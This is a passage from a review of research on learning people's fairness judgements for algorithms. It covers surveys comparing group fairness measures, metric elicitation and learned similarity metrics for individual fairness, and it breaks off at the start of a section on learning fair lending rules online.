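| Error parity | 0% | 3% |
| False discovery parity | 2% | 0% |
| False negative parity | 4% | 0% |
| None above 80% | 14% | 24% |

The result for crime hardly varied with gender, age, education or politics. For example, the choices of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives matched demographic parity. Simulated participants who answered at random rarely matched it, so careless clicking is unlikely to explain the result.

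*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) measures the fairness of people's decisions by demographic parity, partly because earlier studies had found that it captures lay perceptions of fairness better than competing measures.

### What else could explain the answers

Demographic parity is the easiest of the four measures to see because participants only have to count the positive predictions in each group, without checking whether they were right. They might have used this count as a shortcut, even if they would have cared more about errors had they worked them out.

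Srivastava and colleagues tested this possibility with a different interface, which calculated all four measures and showed them in a drop-down menu. In the crime scenario, 17 of 20 participants still matched demographic parity, but only 9 of 20 did in the cancer scenario. The researchers describe both results as majorities, but 9 of 20 is 45%, well below the original 73%. With so few people, the true share could be from about 26% to 66%. The shortcut remains a plausible explanation for some of the cancer answers, but it explains few of the crime answers.

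The list of measures also left out false positive parity, the measure behind ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. It did include false negative parity, but in the crime scenario a false negative is a mistake in the defendant's favour.

A further experiment added false positive parity but removed demographic parity, so the study never compared the two directly. It used the drop-down interface and had 50 participants per scenario. EC2 could not confidently match about half of them with any measure. It matched 32% with false positive parity in the crime scenario and 18% in the cancer scenario. If most people in the original crime experiment had been following false positive parity, the share here should have been far higher than 32%. This supports the original finding, though the two experiments used different interfaces.

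EC2 also can't identify a measure that isn't on its list. The probabilities it assigns to the four listed measures always add up to 100%, so a person who consistently follows some other rule may be matched with whichever of the four gives the most similar answers.

The wording of the question may also have favoured demographic parity. Participants judged which algorithm was more "discriminatory", a word that draws attention to differences in treatment, rather than which one a court or hospital should use. Because the two algorithms were always equally accurate, participants also never had to give up accuracy for equal rates. In the loan example, a perfect forecast approves four people in group A and one in group B, and equalizing the approval rates would require at least three wrong decisions out of ten. The experiment cannot show how many people would accept that loss of accuracy.

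### Accuracy against equality

Srivastava and colleagues studied accuracy separately, in surveys that asked which of three algorithms was morally more desirable:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| A₂ | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| A₃ | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants gave more weight to accuracy when the stakes were high. Accuracy mattered more to them in predicting skin cancer than flu symptoms, and more in decisions about jail time than about bail. This was the only one of the three registered expectations that the results supported.

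The choice between A₁ and A₃ is a weak test of how much people value equality, because A₃ is less accurate for both women and men. Even someone who cared only about accuracy for women would reject it. Comparing A₁ with A₂ is a better test, since A₂ is one point more accurate for women and seven points less accurate for men. "Equality" in these surveys meant equal accuracy, whereas most people's answers in the main experiment had matched equal rates of positive predictions. The surveys therefore do not show how people would trade accuracy against the measure they appeared to prefer.

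### Dropping the fixed list

Two of the same researchers later questioned the assumption that one of the listed measures must be right. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-dependent Mathematical Formulations of Fairness* (Yaghini, Heidari and Krause, 2019) starts from equality of opportunity, the idea that people who deserve the same should have the same chances of benefiting, whatever their circumstances. Equal error rates fit this idea if what a defendant deserves depends only on whether they would reoffend, and if their benefit depends only on the algorithm's prediction.

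Yaghini and colleagues asked 99 people 55 questions each. Some asked which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and others asked which would benefit more from the algorithm's decision. The researchers then fitted linear weights to each person's answers. Participants generally wanted factors such as age and criminal history to count alongside the true and predicted outcomes. The four measures in the earlier experiment used only those outcomes and the person's group, so none of them could represent this view.

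A person may also care about several measures at once. Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, studied an algorithm that predicts whether a donor kidney will be accepted for a patient. They showed participants ten donors, each with ten potential recipients, and asked them to rate the algorithm's fairness from 1 to 7. They then used the ratings of 75 people to learn a single set of weights for

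ψ = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β_Lφ_L,

where each φ is the algorithm's score on one group fairness measure, from −1 to 1, and the weights β add up to 1. The model treats a total near zero as fair. This allows for mixed views, but positive and negative scores can cancel out. An algorithm that scores 0.5 on one measure and −0.5 on another, with equal weights, gets a perfect total even though it fails both. The model also takes surgeons' decisions as the correct outcomes, so an algorithm that copied a surgeon's bias would appear accurate.

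### Learning the weights of a formula

Metric elicitation is a more ambitious way to avoid a fixed list. A metric here is a formula that scores a classifier, which is an algorithm that sorts people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that a person has such a formula in mind without being able to state it, and they recover its weights by asking the person to compare classifiers. With two outcomes and two groups, the formula is

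cost = (1 − λ)(a₁FPR + a₂FNR) + λ(b₁|FPR gap| + b₂|FNR gap|).

FPR and FNR are the overall false positive and false negative rates, and the gaps are the differences in these rates between groups. The weights a₁ and a₂ represent how bad each kind of error is, and b₁ and b₂ represent how bad each gap is. The trade-off λ ranges from 0, where only errors matter, to 1, where only the gaps matter.

Suppose a person has weights of 0.6 for false positives and 0.8 for false negatives in both parts of the formula (these numbers are invented). The two loan algorithms in the EC2 example then compare as follows:

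| | Original algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 0% |
| False positive gap | 25 points | 75 points |
| False negative gap | 25 points | 0 points |
| Cost of errors | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Cost of gaps | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The second algorithm has a lower cost of errors but a higher cost of gaps than the original. The total costs are equal when λ is about 0.29. If the researchers already know the other weights, they can infer from a preference for the original algorithm that λ is above 0.29.

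### Three searches

It would be hard to learn all the weights at once, because every answer depends on all of them. Hiranandani and colleagues separate them by restricting the questions:

1. To learn the error weights, they compare classifiers that have the same error rates in both groups. All the gaps are zero, so only a₁ and a₂ can affect the answer.
2. To learn the fairness weights, they give one group a trivial classifier, such as one that approves everybody, and vary the other group's error rates. That fixes which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values in the formula turn into ordinary subtraction. They repeat this with a different trivial classifier and use the error weights from step 1 to work out b₁ and b₂.
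3. To learn λ, they give one group a classifier that guesses at random. For any two guesses at λ, they calculate the classifiers for the other group that each guess implies, and ask the person to compare them.

Each step uses a form of binary search. The researchers divide the remaining range into quarters, which gives five points including the ends, and ask the person to compare each pair of neighboring points. If the person's preference rises to a single peak and then falls, those four answers show which half of the range contains the peak. They then discard the other half and repeat the process.

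The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, which is efficient for a problem of this kind. It is still large for a person. In the published simulations, each search for error or fairness weights takes

16(q − 1) log₂(π/2ε)

comparisons, where q is the number of error rates and ε is the precision. With two outcomes, two groups and a precision of 0.001, three such searches take about 510 comparisons, and finding λ takes about 40 more. Much of this is repetition that the two-outcome case does not need, but even without it the total would be about 170. Five outcomes and five groups would take about 68,000.

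In these tests, the method closely recovered the randomly generated weights of simulated respondents. Hiranandani and colleagues also prove that the method tolerates some wrong answers, but only when the two options score nearly the same, so the proof does not cover mistakes on easy questions. Some questions would also be strange for a person to answer, because they compare two lending systems that both approve every member of one group.

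The formula cannot represent demographic parity when groups have different base rates, which matters when comparing this work with the Mechanical Turk experiment. A perfect forecast of the loan outcomes has no errors and no gaps in error rates, so its cost is zero whatever the weights are. Yet it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Someone who believes in demographic parity would object strongly, but none of the method's weights can represent that objection.

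### Ten people compare cancer tests

*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to formulas that square the gaps, so that a large gap can count for more than several small ones. Its simulations again used artificial respondents, but an appendix describes a preliminary study with ten people. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes that study more fully.

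The participants compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer. Charts showed how many patients out of 100 each classifier would correctly or wrongly label. The researchers wanted to find one weight, a₀, in the formula

score = a₀ × true negatives + (1 − a₀) × true positives.

Each weight corresponds to a threshold for diagnosing cancer. Someone with a₀ = 0.141 should want the classifier to flag every patient whose estimated chance of cancer is at least 14.1%. The researchers could therefore find a person's weight by searching for their preferred threshold. The search started with the range 0 to 1 and stopped when the range was narrower than 0.05, which took five rounds of four comparisons.

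The participants' weights varied a lot. One person's weights made detecting a cancer 1.8 times as valuable as correctly clearing a healthy patient, while two others' made it 31 times as valuable. Participants then answered 15 random comparisons, and the learned formulas predicted 91% of these answers on average, with a low of 73% for one individual.

The 91% figure is hard to judge because the study had no baseline, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. A simple rule such as "choose the classifier that misses fewer cancers" might have predicted many of the same answers. The interviews give clearer support for asking people to compare classifiers. Everyone could say which kind of error was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse, and participants found comparing two classifiers easier than putting a number on how bad each error was.

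The study included no social groups. It tested whether people can express a trade-off between two kinds of error, but did not test the fairness weights or λ.

### What people know about the groups

In the experiments with EC2, participants had no explanation for any difference between groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, provided one. They asked 85 people to rate systems for predicting cancer in two races, and varied what participants knew about how well a model could do for each race. One question said that a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three combined systems:

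- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B

Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the difference. They rated it significantly higher than the system that gave both races the average accuracy, but its lead over the system that gave both races the higher accuracy was less certain.

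The reason for the difference also seemed to matter. Participants rated the three systems about equally if Race A had better results and much more training data. They more clearly favoured preserving the difference if Race A had worse results despite having more data. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants found a gap more acceptable when it seemed to come from the difficulty of the task than when it could have come from unbalanced data. This explanation relates to infra-marginality, in which error rates differ because the groups themselves differ, even if the algorithm applies the same standard to everyone.

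Some of these ratings are puzzling. Giving both races 88% accuracy helps Race B without hurting Race A, so it is hard to see why 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B would be fairer. Participants may have used the separate models' results as a reference point, which Tong and colleagues call anchoring. They may also have doubted that a system could do that much better for Race B and rated it lower because it seemed unrealistic. The sample is another limitation, because the researchers recruited mainly through technical and student networks and kept fewer than a quarter of the 380 people who started the survey.

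A smaller survey about hiring also found that unequal base rates complicate support for demographic parity. *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* (Burda and van Otterloo, 2026) asked 51 people about 12 statements expressing the principles behind six definitions of fairness. Respondents broadly supported equal error rates and leaving sensitive attributes out of the decision, but they disagreed about demographic parity when base rates differed. Because the survey did not require respondents to choose between principles, they could endorse several that no algorithm could satisfy together.

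### Why the findings clash

One possible explanation is that people want different measures in different situations. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024) tested this in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?* by randomly assigning 213 people to one of three scenarios: predicting who needs intensive care, recognizing the faces of hospital staff, and detecting fraudulent rent payments. They expected people to want equal rates of whichever mistake seemed most harmful.

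Participants saw bar charts of each model's rates for white and non-white people. In one comparison, the first model predicted that 53% of each group needed intensive care, but 24% of these predictions were wrong for white patients and 45% were wrong for non-white patients. The second model predicted that 41% of white patients and 65% of non-white patients needed intensive care, and 35% of these predictions were wrong in both groups. Participants also compared the model they preferred with one that equalized the error rate among negative predictions.

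People recognized that the risks differed between scenarios, but their fairness preferences did not change significantly, except in some subgroups. Their views about risk also had little connection to the measure they chose. With about 70 people per scenario, the study could have missed modest differences, but it gives little evidence that the scenario alone explains why other studies disagree.

Earlier findings about crime support the same conclusion. According to Haider and colleagues, a study by Galen Harrison and colleagues found that people comparing models for predicting reoffending preferred the measure ProPublica used to criticize COMPAS. Srivastava and colleagues also asked about reoffending, but their participants' answers matched demographic parity. The scenarios were nearly the same, but Harrison and colleagues showed people two models at opposite ends of a specific trade-off,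 while Srivastava and colleagues showed individual predictions and inferred a measure from the pattern of answers.

How researchers present the information is therefore a more likely cause. A table of ten people makes it easy to count positive predictions, while a bar chart of error rates makes it easy to compare errors. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect. Their 480 participants relied heavily on the scores they could see when rating how fairly a hypothetical scheme awarded scholarships. This explanation fits the drop in support for demographic parity when Srivastava and colleagues displayed the rates for cancer, but it does not fit their crime results.

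Background information also affects which measure people prefer. Tong and colleagues changed people's preferences by telling them how the groups differed, while keeping the cancer scenario and the style of question the same. Some of the apparent conflict with Srivastava and colleagues arises because the two studies asked about different measures. Tong and colleagues asked about equal accuracy, so their results do not show that people would give up demographic parity when base rates differ.

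To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different formats while keeping the scenario and the available measures the same. A Wharton School project partly shares this aim. In *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Hsiao, Roth and colleagues describe an interactive tool that lets people set an algorithm's risk thresholds and watch the fairness measures change. They plan to study which settings people consider fair and whether the tool's design affects those judgements. Their published abstract gives no results.

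Even a well-designed comparison of group measures would miss some views, because some people prefer measures of how individuals are treated to measures that compare rates between groups. When *EARN Fairness* (2024) let 18 stakeholders choose from a wider list, six ranked counterfactual fairness first, which measures whether a person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. Another five ranked consistency first, which measures whether similar people receive similar predictions.

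## Learning which people should be treated alike

People who care more about how an algorithm treats individuals than about group rates still need a similarity metric, because the rule |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) limits differences in treatment only through the distances the metric assigns. If every two loan applicants are a distance of 1 apart, a lender can follow the rule while approving one and refusing the other, whatever their files contain. If every distance is 0, the lender must give everyone the same chance of approval. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, calls the need for a metric the most significant barrier to using individual fairness in practice.

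A researcher could ask people to rate how different two applicants are on a scale from 0 to 1, but few people are used to putting numbers on similarity, and the ratings have to be consistent with one another. If someone puts A3 and A4 0.1 apart and A4 and A5 0.2 apart, then A3 and A5 can be at most 0.3 apart. Ten applicants form 45 pairs to rate and 120 groups of three in which the ratings must meet this condition.

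A triplet query, such as "Is A4 more like A3 or A5?", is simpler because the answer needs no scale and no memory of earlier numbers. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, cite earlier research suggesting that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones. Ilvento notes that researchers have used relative questions successfully to compare images. Neither work tested whether the same holds for judgements about fairness.

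### Calculating a distance

Several methods for learning a metric assume a Mahalanobis distance, which weights the differences between two people's features:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)).

M is a matrix, or square table of weights, that never produces a negative squared distance. With two features, the formula becomes

d² = m₁₁Δ₁² + 2m₁₂Δ₁Δ₂ + m₂₂Δ₂²,

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the two people. Suppose the features are income, in units of $10,000, and missed payments. The invented weights are m₁₁ = 0.01, m₂₂ = 0.04 and m₁₂ = −0.01.

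| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Distance from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $40,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | $60,000 | 1 | 0.20 |
| R | $40,000 | 3 | 0.40 |
| S | $60,000 | 3 | 0.35 |

For S, the squared distance is 0.04 − 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.12, so the distance is about 0.35. S differs from P in both features but is closer to P than R is, because the negative m₁₂ means that the extra income partly offsets the missed payments.

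If m₁₂ were −0.02, the distance would simplify to |0.1Δ₁ − 0.2Δ₂|, so $20,000 of extra income would exactly cancel one missed payment. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning that the distance depends on a single combination of features. A low rank may be realistic. Ilvento suggests that someone comparing college applicants can't hold every detail in mind and probably relies on a few broad qualities, such as talent and work ethic.

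### Many comparisons and a few numbers

Ilvento's own method works without assuming a Mahalanobis distance or any other formula. It relies on individual fairness setting only an upper limit on how differently two people can be treated, with a lower limit for people who are closer together. A lender that uses distances smaller than the true ones will still stay within the true limits, so a researcher can safely underestimate the distances. Setting every distance to zero would also be safe, but it would force the lender to treat everyone the same.

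One way to get an underestimate is to measure everyone from a single representative person, r. If x is 0.1 from r and y is 0.5 from r, then x and y must be at least 0.4 apart. The method uses this as follows:

1. Sort everyone by distance from r, using triplet queries.
2. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people in the list.
3. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen precision α, split the list in half and repeat step 2 for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that part of the list the smaller number.
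4. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from r.

Suppose eight people are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58 from r, and α is 0.1. Sorting them takes at most 17 triplet answers. The researcher then needs only four numerical answers (0.05, 0.58, 0.12 and 0.50) to assign the first four people a distance of 0.05 from r and the others 0.50. Asking about every pair would take 28 numerical answers. The rounding can overstate the distance between two people by up to α, but the researcher can correct for this by subtracting α from every estimate of that distance.

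With a single representative r, two people who are equally far from r get an estimated distance of zero, even though they could be twice as far from each other as they are from r. Ilvento therefore repeats the process with several representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

The number of representatives needed depends on how tightly people cluster. If each person in the clusters has at least 4% of the population nearby, Ilvento's formula gives about 156 randomly chosen representatives for a 95% chance of covering the clusters. With a sample of 1,000 people, sorting for one representative can take about 9,000 triplet answers, so sorting for all 156 could take 1.4 million answers. Ilvento calls the guarantees conservative and expects choosing representatives more carefully to help. To cover people outside the sample, the method trains classifiers to predict whether a new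 person is within certain distances of each representative.

The main version assumes a fair-minded arbiter with no explicit biases, whose answers are exact, consistent and stable. A second version lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide and give slightly wrong numbers, but the resulting metric has larger errors. Ilvento proves results for both versions but did not test either with people.

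Even a perfect arbiter might disagree with the result. Suppose the arbiter considers a more similar to b than to c, but a and c are equally far from every representative. The method puts a and c at distance zero and may put a and b further apart, which reverses the arbiter's judgement. The result still satisfies individual fairness, which never requires an algorithm to treat different people differently. But as Ilvento points out, most people would object to a tax system that charged the richest and poorest the same rate and the middle class a different one.

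### Learning from noisy comparisons alone

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only triplet answers and allow some of them to be wrong. They assume a Mahalanobis distance and apply the Bradley-Terry model to squared distances:

P(Q is more like P than R is) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d²(P, R) − d²(P, Q))).

For the applicants in the table, the squared distances are 0.16 and 0.04, which gives a probability of 53%. If every distance were five times larger, the probability would be 95%.

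More consistent answers make the learned distances larger, just as they do the weights of a linear utility. Larger distances allow larger gaps in treatment, so if two people agree about who is alike, the one who answers more consistently gets a laxer fairness rule for no moral reason. Olson and colleagues' definition of fairness multiplies the distance by a factor that could correct for this, but someone has to set that factor, and triplet answers don't show what it should be.

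The algorithm has two stages. The first uses a spectral method, meaning one based on a matrix's eigenvectors, which are the directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The second uses gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also fits the weights in logistic regression:

1. For each person, estimate how far away everyone else is. The algorithm simulates a random walk that tends to move towards people whom respondents judged to be further away, so the time it spends at each person indicates their distance.
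2. Combine these estimates into one table and subtract averages to remove unknown constants.
3. Use eigenvectors to find a low-rank matrix that approximately reproduces the table.
4. Starting from that matrix, repeatedly adjust the weights to make the actual triplet answers more probable.

The starting point matters because gradient descent has no guarantee of converging quickly from an arbitrary guess. Olson and colleagues prove that the problem is well behaved near the true matrix and that the spectral stage gets close enough. With high probability, the final error in the matrix is at most

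C(e^−T + 1/n),

where T is the number of steps, n is the number of people being compared and C is a constant. The first term soon becomes negligible, and after that, doubling n halves the bound. However, the proof assumes that respondents answer a fixed share of all possible triplets, so doubling n takes about eight times as many answers.

The proof also assumes that the true metric is a low-rank Mahalanobis distance and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The people being compared must be independent draws from a population in which extreme feature values are rare and distances are not all nearly equal.

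Olson and colleagues' experiments used artificial data and real records about employment, credit card defaults and diabetes, but all the answers were simulated. The artificial datasets had 120 people with 20 features each. The researchers invented a true metric of rank three and generated answers to about half of the possible triplets, or roughly 840,000 answers. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than 2,300 hours to give that many. The estimated metric quickly approached the true one.

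They then trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric and tested them under the true one. The test altered each person's data slightly and measured how much worse the network's prediction became, with a ratio near 1 indicating fairness. The ratios under the two metrics differed by less than 1%. This result is weaker evidence than the direct comparison of the metrics, because a network that gave everyone nearly the same score would also have a ratio near 1 under both.

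### Ratings from former jurors

Wang and colleagues learned metrics from real people, but they used ratings instead of triplet queries because organizations may already have records of past ratings. They recruited 29 people who said they had served on American juries and kept the responses of 20. Each person used a five-point scale to rate how likely each of 200 defendants in the COMPAS data was to reoffend within two years. The researchers then treated defendants with closer ratings as more alike.

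The learned Mahalanobis metrics predicted ratings slightly better than ordinary distance, which weights all features equally. They were also significantly better at identifying which of two defendants was more like a third. In a separate test based on COMPAS's own scores, the better version of one method had an error rate 2 to 5 percentage points lower than ordinary distance, which got 31–40% of the comparisons wrong.

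These ratings are a poor guide to moral preferences. Participants estimated what defendants would do and never said which defendants a court should treat alike. They also earned a bonus for every bail decision that matched the defendant's actual behaviour. Gillen and colleagues' objection to basing similarity on the outcome the algorithm predicts applies here too.

Two people can agree about a defendant's risk and still disagree about how a court should treat that defendant. Participants granted bail to an average of 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%.

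### Constraints without a metric

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask directly about treatment and do not learn a metric at all. For each pair of people, a respondent can choose one of four answers:

- The algorithm must treat them the same.
- It must treat the first person at least as well as the second.
- It must treat the second person at least as well as the first.
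- It may treat them differently.

The two middle answers let a respondent say that Alice deserves a loan at least as much as Bob without saying that they are alike. A metric can't represent this judgment because distance has no direction. The answers also don't have to be consistent with one another in the way that distances do.

Each answer except the last becomes a constraint on the classifier, which assigns each person a probability of a favourable decision. Meeting every constraint exactly may be impossible without losing much accuracy, so Jung and colleagues allow two kinds of slack. The first is a tolerance, γ, which sets how large a gap can be before it counts as a violation. If Alice should do at least as well as Bob, but the classifier gives her a 50% chance and him an 80% chance, the gap is 0.3, and with γ = 0.1 the excess is 0.2. The second is a limit, η, on the average excess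 over all the pairs, with each pair weighted by the share of respondents who asked for that constraint.

The algorithm then finds an accurate classifier within these limits by simulating a game between two players. One player trains a classifier to minimize mistakes plus penalties for unfair gaps, and the other raises the penalties on pairs whose gaps are still too large. After many rounds, the algorithm makes each decision with a classifier chosen at random from those it trained. Jung and colleagues prove that the result is nearly as accurate as the best classifier that satisfies the constraints, if the training step works well. They also prove that, with enough data, average violations among new people will be close to those in the sample, though this does not guarantee fair treatment for any particular new pair.

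To test the method, Jung and colleagues showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. They saw each defendant's demographic details and criminal record, but not whether the defendant reoffended. The participants said only whether the algorithm should treat the two defendants equally, so the study did not test the one-directional answers.

The trade-off between fairness and accuracy varied widely between participants. Some people's constraints allowed large reductions in unfairness for a small loss of accuracy, while others' required almost the worst possible trade-off. The lowest possible error rate was 32%, and the strictest constraints raised the error rate to 50%. Error rates generally rose with the number of constraints a participant asked for, with a correlation of about 0.69. The choice of pairs also mattered, since error rates varied by almost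 8 percentage points among participants who chose around 16 constraints when γ was 0.3.

When the researchers pooled all 1,432 constraints, the classifier could reach the lowest error rate while violating the average constraint by about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. Enforcing participants' views more strictly also tended to reduce the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants, but had much less effect on gaps between other racial groups.

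Jung and colleagues call these findings preliminary and warn against using them to change COMPAS, because the students were not people the tool affects. They measured accuracy on the training data and do not report whether participants considered the resulting classifiers fair.

### When the standard changes

A community may revise its view of which people are alike after a lender or court has already started using an algorithm. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asks how much the algorithm's scores must change in response, and measures this change by the largest change to any one person's score. Shah separates the judgement about which pairs of people the algorithm should treat similarly from the judgement about how large a gap between their scores is acceptable.

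Suppose two people have scores of 0 and 0.4, and the community reduces the permitted gap from 0.4 to 0.1. The gap between their scores must shrink by 0.3. Moving each score by half that amount, to 0.15 and 0.25, keeps the larger of the two changes as small as possible, at 0.15. If the community instead raises the permitted gap from 0.1 to 0.4, no scores have to change, because scores within 0.1 of each other are also within 0.4.

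With more people, the limits form chains. If A's and B's scores can differ by at most 0.1, and B's and C's can differ by at most 0.1, then A's and C's can differ by at most 0.2. The largest change any score needs is half the largest amount by which any pair's gap exceeds the limit these chains imply.

Adapting can require larger changes to the scores if the algorithm must also keep to the old standard, or if it must change before the community has settled on a new one. In Shah's example, rescaled here to whole numbers, four people have scores of 0, 4, 8 and 12. The old standard allows a gap of up to 4 between neighbours. The new standard will reduce this limit to 2, either for the two outer pairs or for the middle pair.

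| What the scores must satisfy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old standard | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| New limit on the outer pairs | 1 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| The same new limit and the old standard | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Both possible new standards | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 |

Bringing the outer pairs together widens the gap between persons 2 and 3 to 6, which breaks the old standard. Keeping the old standard doubles the cost, and preparing for both possible new standards triples it.

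Shah proves that these are the largest possible increases for four people. For n people, keeping the old standard can multiply the cost by up to n/2, rounded down. Acting before the new standard is known can multiply it by up to n − 1, compared with the cost under the possible standard with the highest cost. With 100 people, the factors are 50 and 99.

Even when these factors are large, the changes to scores are limited. On a scale from 0 to 1, giving everyone a score of 0.5 would satisfy any standard of this kind, so no score has to move by more than 0.5. A factor of 99 can therefore occur only when adapting to each possible standard would require very small changes to scores. Setting a minimum size for every permitted gap also limits the factors. With a minimum of 0.1, they cannot exceed 5 for keeping the old standard and 9 for acting early.

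Learning which pairs the new standard covers may therefore be more urgent than learning the exact permitted gap. In the two-person example, giving both people a score of 0.2 would satisfy any permitted gap at a cost of 0.2, compared with the minimum of 0.15. Shah proves that, in one family of cases with separate pairs, equalizing scores costs at most twice the minimum if the new limit is no more than half the current gap. In those cases, the number of answers about acceptable gaps needed to get close to the minimum can grow with the square of n.

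### How large a gap people accept

Shah used COMPAS data to ask ten annotators about 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. The annotators said whether a risk tool should treat the two defendants in each pair similarly. Their agreement scores were 0.55 for black defendants and 0.51 for white defendants, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Shah then fitted a separate Mahalanobis distance to the majority's answers for each group.

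In a second study, 30 black and 30 white respondents each judged 200 pairs of people that the fitted distances classed as similar. For each pair, they saw two risk scores and said whether the gap was acceptable. Their answers set the scale, which triplet answers do not determine. The study estimated the gap that each respondent was equally likely to accept or reject. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median was 0.039 for black respondents and 0.063 for white respondents.

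Shah does not conclude that the two populations differ, because another way of summarizing the answers gave a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because black respondents judged only black defendants and white respondents judged only white defendants. The difference could come from the respondents' values or from the cases they saw.

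Shah then used the two medians as limits for testing risk models. One model had been trained with a looser limit of 0.1. Retraining it with the medians as limits reduced the share of similar pairs with too large a gap from 22% to 3% and lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%.

Shah removed every observed violation with a much simpler change, shrinking all the scores to a tenth of their original distance from 0.5. For example, scores of 0.35 and 0.65 become 0.485 and 0.515, a small enough gap for either group of respondents. But a court that detains everyone above 0.5 still releases the first defendant and detains the second. A limit on score gaps does little for people when a cut-off turns the scores into decisions. It works better when the score is itself the chance of a favourable decision, as in Dwork and colleagues' original proposal.

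The choice of pairs can also leave people unprotected. Shah's standards compare people only within the same community, so an algorithm could satisfy them by giving everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1.

### Biased and divided respondents

A learned metric can reproduce the prejudices of the people who supplied the answers. If respondents regard applicants from different neighbourhoods as dissimilar even when their finances are identical, the metric will put those applicants far apart, and the fairness rule will allow a lender to treat them differently. Testing the metric on further answers from the same respondents will not reveal this bias, because those answers share it. Under Jung and colleagues' method, such respondents could leave these pairs unprotected or demand that applicants from one neighbourhood always do at least as well as those from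 the other.

Jung and colleagues anticipate this criticism and reply that bias and fairness are subjective in their framework, which aims to produce a model that the chosen stakeholders consider unbiased. They add that anyone who wants a more neutral standard should address that when deciding whom to ask and how. This position is coherent, but it means that a learned metric is evidence of what certain people believe, not of whether their beliefs are fair.

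Ilvento suggests a partial check for hidden bias. A researcher could ask an arbiter whether a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, should affect a particular comparison. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters could judge the same case with that feature removed or changed. A different answer would suggest that the feature influenced the original judgement. But other details in a file often hint at race or gender, and sometimes an arbiter needs that information to judge fairly.

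Disagreement causes a different problem when researchers fit one metric to everyone's answers. Suppose half the respondents care only about income and half only about missed payments. When asked whether P is more like Q or R, the first group picks R, who has the same income as P, and the second picks Q, who has missed the same number of payments as P. Olson and colleagues' model would place Q and R equally far from P, which nobody believes. It would also treat the disagreement as noise and tend to shrink all the distances, producing a stricter fairness rule than either group's answers alone would.

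Researchers could instead learn a separate metric from each arbiter. When arbiters disagree slightly, Ilvento suggests using the smallest distance any of them gives for each pair of applicants. This respects everyone's demands for similar treatment, but one arbiter who saw no relevant differences between applicants could force the lender to give them all the same chance. When arbiters disagree strongly, Ilvento recommends that they discuss the particular cases, since the cause may be a difference in expertise, an error in the data or a real lack of consensus in society. Keeping the metrics separate also lets researchers add or remove an arbiter without starting again.

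## Learning from feedback while decisions are being made

The people questioned by Shah and by Jung and colleagues judged past cases, so no defendant's treatment depended on how quickly an algorithm learned. A lender that learns what is fair while it is lending has a harder problem. Its early decisions rest on poor guesses about who will repay and what people consider fair, and real applicants are harmed when those guesses are wrong. Its decisions also limit what it can learn, because it finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Researchers therefore judge algorithms that learn this way by the mistakes they make while learning as well as by the rule they finally learn.

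### Regret and unfairness

In this research, a learner's regret is its total shortfall against the best fixed rule that is already fair.

For example, suppose a lender has one loan to give each day, and the two applicants are always like Q and P in the earlier table, whom the regulator considers 0.2 apart. Q has a 90% chance of repaying and P has a 60% chance. A repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default earns nothing. The most profitable fair rule gives Q a 60% chance of the loan and P a 40% chance, which earns $780 a day on average. A lender that doesn't know the regulator's distance might proceed like this:

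| Day | Q's chance | P's chance | Expected earnings | Regret | Does the regulator object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | $825 | −$45 | Yes |
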